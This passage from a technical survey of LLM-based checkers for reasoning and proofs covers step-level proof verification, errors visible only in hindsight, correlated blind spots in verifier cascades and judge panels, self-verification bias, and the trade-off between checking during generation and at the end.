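Some of these prompts alone led the models to reject over a third of the correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any prompt turned up a fault would have produced too many false alarms. The final method instead combines 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favorable. Five calls use the same general prompt, and seven use specialized ones, such as a prompt to check how the proof applies theorems. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by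 up to 15.9%, and brought Qwen3.5-35B to about the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models could apparently find most of the errors but needed several different instructions.

### Checking a hard proof in pieces

Two other projects from 2026 changed what the checker reads or has to write. In June, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) introduced a method in which an AI agent has to expand each step of a proof into a detailed argument. The agent lists what the step takes from the proof, what it takes from outside, and which trivial facts it uses. A step passes only if the agent can give a proof or a precise source for every outside result. To mark a step as flawed, the agent has to name a specific false statement or invalid inference and then confirm the error in a second check. If the agent makes no progress in five consecutive rounds,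 it rejects the proof.

Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of research problems, 11 valid and 10 flawed. For a flawed proof, a method had to judge it flawed and point to a wrong step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reading the whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
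| Codex 5.4 reading sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Codex 5.4 expanding every step | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The agent rejected every flawed proof, including one that all three simpler methods had accepted. But reading sentence by sentence, without the detailed expansions, gave the same total of 18 correct verdicts out of 21. Adding the expansions caught one more flawed proof but also led to the rejection of one more valid one. With only ten flawed proofs in the sample, a checker that misses a quarter of them on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

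Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when given a simple prompt to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that the model had seen discussions of these public problems during training, which would make its result uninformative. The same concern applies to the other models, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure.

The agent's three wrongful rejections came from conventions that specialists don't write down. For example, one proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists in that field assume they are positive. The agent's objection was correct based on the text alone, so whether it counts as a false alarm depends on who the proof is for.

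Pseudo-formalization borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, published in May, describe four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other modules it uses.
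2. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions of the modules it uses are correct.
3. Another call compares the reported errors with a chosen standard of strictness and gives a verdict.
4. The system repeats the process, up to eight times in the main tests, and rejects the proof if any run does.

One competition solution shows why this can help. An early result says that a certain set can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later step wrongly treats this as meaning that all nonzero members have the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ is a counterexample, since it contains no such pair but its members have different signs. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the module puts them side by side.

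With GPT-5.4 mini as the checker and eight runs, pseudo-formalization found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. A plain judge found about as many, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The team also collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and roughly 40% of these known errors went undetected even after eight runs.

A smaller test used 16 proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. Here the judge had to explain each error as well as locate it. With GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a plain judge, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched a referee's.

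As with Lean, the translation can introduce mistakes, for example if the model repairs a gap in the original proof without marking the change. An optional stage compares the translation with the original, and results on Hard2Verify were worse without it. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training generators to write in modules from the start, which would avoid the translation and let a checker read each module as soon as it was finished. As tested, both pseudo-formalization and Sun's method need a complete proof.

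### Errors visible only in hindsight

Even a very careful step checker may have too little to go on at the moment a mistake happens. Consider this problem: pens cost 3 euros and notebooks cost 5. Mia buys at least one of each and spends exactly 19 euros. How many pens does she buy? The only answer is 3, along with 2 notebooks. Suppose the generator writes:

| Step | What the model writes | Allowed by what precedes it? | Fits the next step? |
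|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mia buys 1 notebook for 5 euros | yes | yes |
| 2 | That leaves 19 − 5 = 14 euros for pens | yes | no |
| 3 | With 14 euros she buys exactly 4 pens | no, 4 pens cost 12 euros | |

A checker that reads the steps in order accepts steps 1 and 2 and rejects step 3, but the mistake was choosing one notebook in step 1. Rewriting step 3 can't help, because no whole number of pens costs 14 euros.

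Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, formalized this gap in September. Let $I_i=1$ if the question and earlier steps support step $i$, and $O_i=1$ if step $i$ is a valid basis for the next one. A forward checker stops at the first step with $I_i=0$. A checker that also looks one step ahead stops at the first step where either value is 0:

$$\tau_{\text{forward}}=\min\{i: I_i=0\}, \qquad \tau_{\text{both}}=\min\{i: I_i=0 \text{ or } O_i=0\}.$$

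In the example, $\tau_{\text{forward}}=3$ and $\tau_{\text{both}}=2$. The team proves that $\tau_{\text{both}}$ is never later than $\tau_{\text{forward}}$ and is sometimes earlier, and that no rule based only on the values of $I_i$ can always find $\tau_{\text{both}}$, because two chains can have the same values of $I_i$ and different values of $O_i$. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. They concern the point where the problem becomes visible, which in the example is still one step after the mistake.

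The team's method, PRO, traces the mistake further back by listing several suspect steps, rewriting each in turn and testing whether the inconsistency disappears. Rewriting step 2 changes nothing, since 19 − 5 is 14. Changing step 1 to two notebooks leaves 9 euros, which buys exactly 3 pens, so step 1 is the likely source.

PRO's benefit varied widely by task. On the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, its combined score ranged from 0.2 points below a forward checker's to 1.1 points above it across four models. Most steps in such problems calculate a number from known ones, so a checker can usually test each step immediately. In medical reasoning, an early diagnosis can look plausible until later findings contradict it. On 450 chains of this kind, half of them with planted errors, PRO located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors but accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the correct chains.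 In a puzzle that requires repeated sums, PRO did slightly worse on the shortest chains, but its results improved with chain length, reaching an advantage of about 10 points on the longest.

The standard determines whether step 1 counts as an error when the generator writes it. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) defines the first error as the first step that the preceding text doesn't support. By that rule, a checker could reject step 1 immediately, because nothing in the question supports the claim that Mia bought one notebook. But it would also have to reject the correct guess of two notebooks, which has no more support at that point. A more lenient checker would accept both guesses.

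To tell the two guesses apart, the checker has to try the next steps itself and notice that 14 is not a multiple of 3. A capable checker can do that here, but on a hard problem it may require solving the problem. Alternatively, the generator can continue and, if several rewrites of a flagged step fail, roll back to an earlier step.

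## Whether checkers miss the same errors as the models they check

When a checker misses 30% of errors, an obvious remedy is to run several checkers and keep an answer only if they all accept it. Five checkers that miss errors independently of each other will all miss the same one with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. But if the five have identical blind spots, the last four add nothing and the system still misses 30%. (A blind spot is a kind of error that the generator makes and the checker reliably accepts.)

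Real checkers fall between these extremes. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions. In many systems, the generator and the checker are the same model with different instructions. A checker can miss the same errors as the generator, the other checkers, or both.

### Why later checks catch less

Some errors are easier to catch than others. Suppose a check misses 10% of a generator's obvious errors and 50% of its subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so it misses 30% on average. After one check, five out of six remaining errors are subtle, so a second check of the same kind misses 43% of them all. Five such checks let through 1.6% of the original errors, more than six times as many as five independent checks that each miss 30%.

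Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, develops this effect into a general theory. Each wrong answer has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check, and the system returns an answer only if it passes all $k$ checks. Let $p_0$ be the share of answers that are right before any checking. If there are no false alarms, the share of right answers among those that pass is

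$$r_k=\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ is the chance that an error passes all $k$ checks, averaged over the generator's errors. If $\alpha$ were the same for every error, this chance would shrink exponentially as checks were added. Any variation in $\alpha$ makes it shrink more slowly, because the errors that pass the early checks are also the most likely to pass the later ones.

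Han measures the variation by the correlation between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer. A correlation of 0 means every error is equally likely to pass, and 1 means each error either always passes or never does. The table is for the case where half the answers are right at the start, a check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation is 0.3.

| Checks | Errors that pass them all, if independent | Errors that pass them all, if correlated | Accepted answers that are right, if independent | Accepted answers that are right, if correlated |
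|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 15% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Five correlated checks miss 20 times as many errors as five independent ones. The fifth correlated check misses 74% of the errors that reach it. It would take about 37 correlated checks to match five independent ones.

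A true blind spot is worse, because no number of checks removes it. If a share $b$ of errors always passes, the share of accepted answers that are right can never exceed

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,b}.$$

With half the answers right at the start and a blind spot covering 10% of errors, the ceiling is 91%.

False alarms can make extra checks harmful. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and both probabilities vary from answer to answer. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are right rises from 50% with no checks to 69% with one and 79% with five, but falls to 62% with 20. By then most correct answers have failed at least one check, while the remaining errors are ones that nearly every check accepts. Han's suggested remedy, generating new answers until one passes, would return the same mix of right and wrong answers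 unless the generator also improved, because these percentages already describe only the answers that pass.

A developer can estimate the correlation by running a checker twice on the generator's known errors. Suppose each run accepts 30 errors out of 100. If the runs were independent, both would accept about 9 of the same errors. If both accept the same 15, the correlation is $(0.15-0.09)/(0.3\times0.7)$, or about 0.29. The errors have to come from the generator in use, because a checker that is good at catching other models' mistakes may still be poor at catching this generator's.

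Blind spots are harder to measure because an error that the checker always passes looks much like one it passes 97% of the time. The difference affects the ceiling, which in Han's example is 91% if a tenth of errors always pass and 100% if that tenth pass 97% of the time. Five verdicts per error would barely be enough to tell the two cases apart, but 50 would be enough.

Han tested these methods only on synthetic data. With eight verdicts for each of 4,000 simulated errors, the theory predicted that 95.4% of answers would be right after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. The simulation followed the theory's assumptions, so the match shows that the estimates work when those assumptions hold, but not that real checkers behave this way.

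### Models accept their own mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of real generators and checkers. It used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. The checkers judged finished answers, not single steps.

The team's main measure is the "verifier gain":

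$$\text{gain}=\text{precision}-\text{solver accuracy}.$$

A checker's gain is its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus solver accuracy (the share of all the generator's answers that are right). Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is 22 points. If the checker accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if most of its verdicts are correct because the generator is usually right.

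The gain estimates what a system could achieve by generating answers until the checker accepts one. It is best read as an upper limit, since retrying can't help with a problem that the generator never solves. In a test with 144 pairs of models, the gain predicted the actual improvement well, and more accurately when the system allowed ten attempts than three.

Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, answers from others in their family (such as a large Llama model checking a smaller one), and answers from other families. Checking across families brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

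Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This fits the survival effect in Han's theory, because an error left after a model checks its own work has already passed one check by that model.

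The team also measured how similar the models' written solutions were. The checker accepted more wrong answers in pairs with more similar solutions, and the gain was smaller for pairs from different families.

These results don't fully isolate the effect of shared blind spots. A strong model that checks its own answers can improve them only a little, because most are already right. When it checks answers from other model families, many come from weaker models, so there are more errors to remove. Stronger models also tend to fail on harder problems, where any checker would struggle. A fairer test would give different checkers the same wrong answers.

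Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation without the answer key. They accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average.

To test whether the models were simply lenient, the team had each one judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for the others' errors. A checker that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

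This is the clearest evidence that a model judges its own mistakes poorly. It agrees with Tsui's finding that models recover less often from errors in their own replies. But Jin and colleagues hid who had written each answer, so the models must have favored something in the errors themselves. The 71.0% probably overstates the problem for other subjects. The team also tested five of the models on general image questions, where they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often than on medical ones. Reading a scan also differs from checking a written argument, where the evidence is in the text.

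Errors that a checker accepts tend to persist when a system relies on its verdicts. Jin and colleagues let each model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and accepted as correct by the model. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

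### How many votes a panel is worth

Using several different models as judges helps most when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the errors were among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies "A man is making music" but neither implies nor contradicts "A man is famous". A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's choice as the right answer. The main test used 1,000 pairs.

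The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Doubling the panel to 18 similar judges would raise this only to about 2.35, and no panel with this correlation can exceed 2.6.

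The panel's majority vote was therefore hardly better than the best single model, at 72.0% correct compared with 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. If the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time in the main test, allowing for how much people disagreed about each pair.

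Even when all nine judges gave a pair the same label, as they did for 319 pairs, the label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy, or combining them in other standard ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for judges with independent errors.

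Having the judges write out their reasoning increased the overlap in their errors, raising the correlation to 0.456 and reducing the panel's worth to 1.94 votes. Generative checkers, which also rely on written reasoning, may have the same problem, although the judges' task of deciding whether one sentence implies another takes far less reasoning than checking a proof.

These figures don't apply directly to reasoning errors. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and when 55 out of 100 people choose one label, a panel that chooses another isn't clearly wrong. But ambiguity explains only part of the overlap. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and it was worth 1.99 on a set of questions about which of two chatbot responses is better. In mathematics, the overlap could be smaller because a checker can recompute a result, or larger because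 every model fails on the same few hard steps.

### Accuracy or independence

Checkers with fewer shared errors aren't necessarily more independent, because more accurate checkers also have fewer errors to share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two checkers accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

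$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the share of errors that two independent checkers would both miss, and the other term is what correlation adds. Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, miss the same 15.3% of errors, as in the table above. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this share to 13.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but using checkers that each miss only 20% reduces it to 8.8%.

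For a pair of checkers, then, accuracy can matter more than independence, but independence becomes relatively more important as the number of checks grows. With five checks and the same kind of variation as in the table, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts missed errors from 4.9% to 2.7%, while lowering each check's miss rate to 20% instead cuts them to 2.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues used the formula to compare two ways of getting a verdict from a model. One used the model's text output, measuring the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other used a small probe trained on the model's activations, similar to the probes in *ReProbe*. The researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of true and false claims.

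With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both of two models' text outputs, and 9.1% were accepted by both of two probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The share of false claims that both would accept if their errors were independent fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the share due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs (correlations of 0.28 and 0.25).

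Activations may therefore contain better evidence than a one-word answer, but they don't appear to provide an independent check. The comparison also favors the probes, because they learned from labeled claims while the models answered without such training or written reasoning. Since both models judged the same fixed claims, the results don't measure how well one catches mistakes that the other wrote.

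The paper also gives a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. When exactly one of two claims is true, such as "89 is more than 55" and "89 is less than 55", a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models' text outputs agreed on were false, but this test could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

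### Using another model family

The studies seem to disagree about whether a checker from another family helps.

| Study | What the checkers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Solutions written by the models | Largest gains when the checker came from another family |
| Jin and colleagues | Wrong answers written by the models | Every checker was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' |
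| Kohli | Sentence pairs written by people | Error correlation of 0.39 across families and 0.44 within them |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Fixed true and false claims | With one type of probe, correlation of 0.26 across families and 0.36 within them, but little change in shared errors |

The difference probably comes from what the checkers had to judge. A generator's mistakes are by definition ones that it gave enough probability to generate, so the same model is especially likely to accept them. Another model has no such bias towards those errors. Fixed questions don't create this bias for any model, and the overlap that remains on them comes from questions that are hard or misleading for all the models.

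If this is right, replacing self-checking with a different model should bring most of the benefit, and adding more families to a panel should bring less. Kohli's results are consistent with this. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the original panel of nine. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less error overlap across families than within them, but its other measures of association point in the opposite direction.

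A checker from another family can also be worse. In the data from Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, while the average difference between same-family and different-family pairs was only one percentage point. A developer would do better to test several candidates on the generator's own errors than to choose a checker by its family.

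Some firms have already adopted this remedy informally. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that leaders of British businesses use one AI system to check facts from another. The article cites a survey by the market research company GWI, which found that 81% of the leaders use AI as an everyday tool and that 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

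These percentages show that undetected errors are common in business, but they don't measure how many errors a second system catches. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that checking facts this way is less effective than checking mathematics or logic. To confirm a fact from memory, a checker needs the same knowledge that the generator needed to state it. If neither model has that knowledge, the user learns little from asking both and would do better to look up the original source.

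### Hiding the generator's work

A checker might also accept an error because the generator's argument is persuasive. Naik and colleagues saw their smaller judges repeat a flawed proof's reasoning and approve the proof. Hiding the argument from the checker could prevent this. For step 2 of the bakery chain, the system could ask the checker to compute 144 − 89 without showing it the generator's answer of 65, then compare the two answers.

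Jin and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea by hiding the proposed answer. The model looked at the image and answered the question again in a fresh conversation. When the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. This method missed 83% to 95% of errors, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for ordinary self-checking, in which the model sees its answer.

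Hiding a model's first answer when it checks its own work stops it from copying its mistake, but a model that misreads a scan once will often misread it again. The repeated error then looks like confirmation. A different model might do better because it may not have the same weakness.

The experiment doesn't show whether hiding only the argument would help, since medical image questions contain little written argument. In mathematics, the reasoning can mislead a checker, but it also shows where to look for a mistake. A checker that receives only "128 euros" has to solve the whole bakery problem to reject it, whereas one that can read the chain only needs to notice the subtraction in step 2. Hiding the result of a single step avoids this trade-off when the checker can recompute that step, as it can with arithmetic. Hiding the result is harder for a step such as "therefore the function is continuous",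 because the result is the claim the checker has to test.

### Using another kind of evidence

A more promising approach is to change what the verdict depends on. Jin and colleagues developed a method called MirageCheck that does this with a single model. Suppose the model has said that a scan shows fluid around the left lung, and has accepted its own answer:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time says the fluid is on the right. The system turns the disagreement into a narrow question: on which side is the fluid?
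2. A fresh run of the model receives only the image and the narrow question, and records what it observes.
3. Another run decides which of the two answers the recorded observation supports. The system keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it.

The new answer doesn't count as a vote. It only helps to identify a detail that could prove the original wrong.

In the paper's main results, MirageCheck missed 39.5% of errors on average, while the best alternative, which had the model describe the image before judging the answer, missed 58.9%. The abstract gives a smaller improvement of 14.6 points. Part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong. The same results imply that MirageCheck rejected about 38% of correct answers, compared with 16% for ordinary self-checking. Its balanced accuracy was 61.2%; guessing would give 50%. MirageCheck's narrower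 question helps, but the same model still has to read the image.

External checks are more independent because their evidence doesn't come from a model. A calculator returns 55 for 144 − 89 even if every model on a panel accepts 65. Han likewise recommends changing the source of evidence, or at least the model family, when checks are highly correlated.

An external check that catches only some errors can help more than running the same checker many times. In the earlier example, a blind spot covering 10% of errors kept the share of right answers at or below 91%, however many times the same checker ran. An external check that caught half of the errors in that blind spot, with no false alarms, would raise the limit to 95%. But it would have to catch errors that the models miss. If the blind spot consists of misread questions, a calculator will confirm the arithmetic without raising the limit.

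## Whether checking during generation beats checking at the end

A system can check each reasoning step before the generator writes the next one. It can also let the generator finish several chains and return the one the checker scores highest, a method called best-of-N. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation, because almost any method improves when it can write more text.

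### Twenty choices

In theory, checking during generation can take far less computation than checking at the end. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares two systems that both have a perfect checker. One generates whole answers until the checker accepts one, while the other rejects bad steps as they appear. The computation needed for step-by-step checking grows in proportion to the length of the answer, but checking only whole answers can require exponentially more as answers get longer.

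Suppose an answer consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination is right. A generator that guesses at random needs about a million attempts, or 21 million choices, if its answers are checked only at the end. It needs only about 40 choices if a perfect checker judges each one immediately. This advantage shrinks quickly as the generator improves.

| Chance that each choice is right | Choices written when rejecting whole answers | Choices written when rejecting single choices |
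|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 million | 40 |
| 90% | 164 | 22 |
| 99% | 24 | 20 |

Early checking therefore saves the most computation when the generator is weak or the chain is long. But in this theory, a perfect step checker has to know how likely the generator is to reach an acceptable answer from any partial chain. Computing that exactly is usually infeasible, so developers train a model to estimate it, as Wang and colleagues did for *Math-Shepherd*.

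### Small errors in a long chain

Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter example to show how small errors in these estimates build up. The generator writes a string in which each letter is "a", "b" or "c" with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no "c". With a perfect checker, the system would use "a" and "b" equally often. If the checker instead rates every partial string ending in "a" 10% too high and is otherwise perfect, the system picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

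In a string of 100 letters, that means about 52 a's instead of 50, which nobody would notice. In a string of 10,000 letters, it means about 5,240 instead of 5,000, an excess of almost five standard deviations. At that length, the system's outputs hardly overlap with those a perfect checker would have produced.

None of these strings contains a c, so all of them are still acceptable. The example shows that small errors can bias a system towards one kind of answer, which matters if the user wants a representative sample. The bias does no harm here to someone who needs only one right answer, but it would if the steps the checker overrates led to dead ends.

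In a second example, the checker's scores arrive one step late, so they don't help choose the current step and the output is no better than unguided writing. A late score still shows whether the previous step was good, but a system can use that information only if it can go back to that step. The problem about pens and notebooks was similar, because the wrong guess became visible only later.

### Going back at random

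The team's algorithm, VGB, lets the system delete its latest step as well as add a new one. It chooses between these moves at random, using the following weights:

- **Adding a step:** the generator's probability for that step, multiplied by the checker's score for the chain with the step included.
- **Deleting the latest step:** the checker's score for the current chain.

In the three-letter example, VGB still moves to strings that end in "a" slightly too often. But the inflated score also makes it delete that "a" slightly too often, so the two biases cancel out. In the middle of a string, it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if it is an "a" and 48.8% of the time if it is a "b". Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the final check is exact and the step scores are wrong by no more than a fixed factor, the distribution of VGB's finished answers comes arbitrarily close to the right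 one, however long the chain is.

With a perfect checker, VGB deletes a step as often as it adds one, so it drifts back and forth and needs roughly $n^2$ moves to finish $n$ steps. The basic version in the paper can need about $n^3$, but a small change reduces this. For 20 choices, the $n^2$ estimate suggests hundreds of moves, far more than 40 but far fewer than a million attempts.

The experiments mostly measure how closely the output matches the target distribution. In the three-letter task with a trained checker, VGB came closer than ordinary step-by-step rejection, and its advantage grew with length. In a task designed to delay the checker's feedback, it also found acceptable answers faster. With a small Qwen model writing test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70 but did about as well as step-by-step rejection on two other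 measures. When the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

These are small tasks, and none is the kind of mathematical or scientific problem that step checkers usually judge. According to the paper, the benefits also largely depend on extra computation. A later project, *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), adapted the method to image generation and robot planning and compared search methods using equal amounts of computation. With about 65,000 model evaluations, a system that could move both forward and backward scored 52.0 for image quality, compared with 47.9 for one that could only move forward. Nobody has yet shown a similar advantage for long reasoning chains with equal computation.

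### One flag in seven

False alarms cause a more immediate problem for early checking. Suppose a chain has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. The checker catches 80% of wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. On average it raises 0.8 correct flags and $99 \times 0.05 = 4.95$ false ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+4.95} \approx 14\%,$$

or about one in seven. The checker is right about most steps, but correct steps are so common that even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the flags.

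The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to a flag. The figures in the table are for a chain of 100 correct steps, assuming false alarms are independent.

| Response to a flag | Cost of the false alarms |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the flagged step | About 5 extra steps |
| Start the whole chain again | About 3,400 steps in all to finish one chain |
| Ask a person | About 5 needless interruptions |
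| Stop and return no answer | The system loses 99.4% of correct chains |

A system that stops at every flag would hardly ever finish, but one that rewrites only the flagged step loses little.

A second check on each flagged step would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 72% of the steps that both checks flagged would be wrong. The pair would miss 36% of errors, though, compared with 20% for a single check. Two runs of the same model would probably do worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

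### Step checkers and answer checkers in 14 subjects

An answer checker checks each chain once, so it has only one chance to raise a false alarm. If a step checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and one rejected step is enough to reject the whole chain, 60% of correct ten-step chains pass but only 13% of correct forty-step chains do.

This may be one reason step checkers do worse outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained step checkers and answer checkers from the same base models. They made two versions of each, one that returns only a number and one that writes out its reasoning first.

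In mathematics, the step checker that returned a number beat the answer checker that returned a number, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Of the two generative checkers, the answer checker did slightly better. The team then tested all four on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. The two checkers that returned numbers did about equally well on these questions. The generative answer checker was the best overall, and the generative step checker wasn't competitive.

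Lee and colleagues give several explanations:

- **Recoveries:** In their mathematics test, 15.3% of chains contained a wrong step but ended on the right answer. Step checkers judged these chains especially badly, because their training treats everything after the first error as wrong.
- **Length:** Step checkers lost more accuracy than answer checkers as chains got longer.
- **Noisy labels:** A language model labeled the steps in the 14 subjects, because expert labels would have cost too much. When the team added random errors to human labels in mathematics, the step checker that returned numbers deteriorated sharply.
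- **Missing long examples:** The generative step checker trained only on written checks that matched the label of every step up to the first error. This filter removed many long chains and left about 94,000 examples, compared with 172,000 for the generative answer checker.

The team also proves that a step checker's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an answer checker's stays within a fixed limit. This contrast comes partly from the assumption that an answer checker's random error doesn't grow with length, so the measurements are better evidence.

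Rejecting a chain that recovers is a mistake if only the answer matters, but not always if the user needs sound reasoning.

All four checkers judged finished chains, so the study compares scoring methods and doesn't directly test when to check. It is still relevant to timing, because a system that checks during generation has to score unfinished chains, before it is clear whether the generator will recover from an error.

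### The same checker, early and late

A more direct test uses the same step checker both during generation and at the end. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) did this on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a Qwen generator and a step checker with 7 billion parameters each.

The generator wrote eight chains for the late check, and the system returned the one with the highest score at its last step. The comparison also included several early methods. The simplest wrote six versions of each step and kept the best. Beam search kept the best four partial chains at each step. Monte Carlo tree search finished chains from many branching points and used their final scores to decide where to branch next.

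| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over eight finished chains | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of eight finished chains | 72.7% | 82 |
| Best of six versions of each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Checking at the end matched or beat every method that checked during generation, and beam search and tree search used far more tokens. Keeping the best version of each step used about a third fewer tokens than checking at the end but was about one point less accurate.

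Tree search's average was pulled down by one set of science and mathematics questions, on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for the late check. Without that set, tree search would have led by 73.0% to 72.6%, though still with 11 times the computation. On the 60 AIME problems, the late check solved 9, beam search 14 and tree search 15. Early checking may help on hard problems, but 60 is a small sample, and the late check was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench, a larger set of difficult problems.

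Cinquin and colleagues blame the checker's scores. The scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the answer was right near the end of a chain, compared with about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Early checking relies on the less reliable earlier scores at every step.

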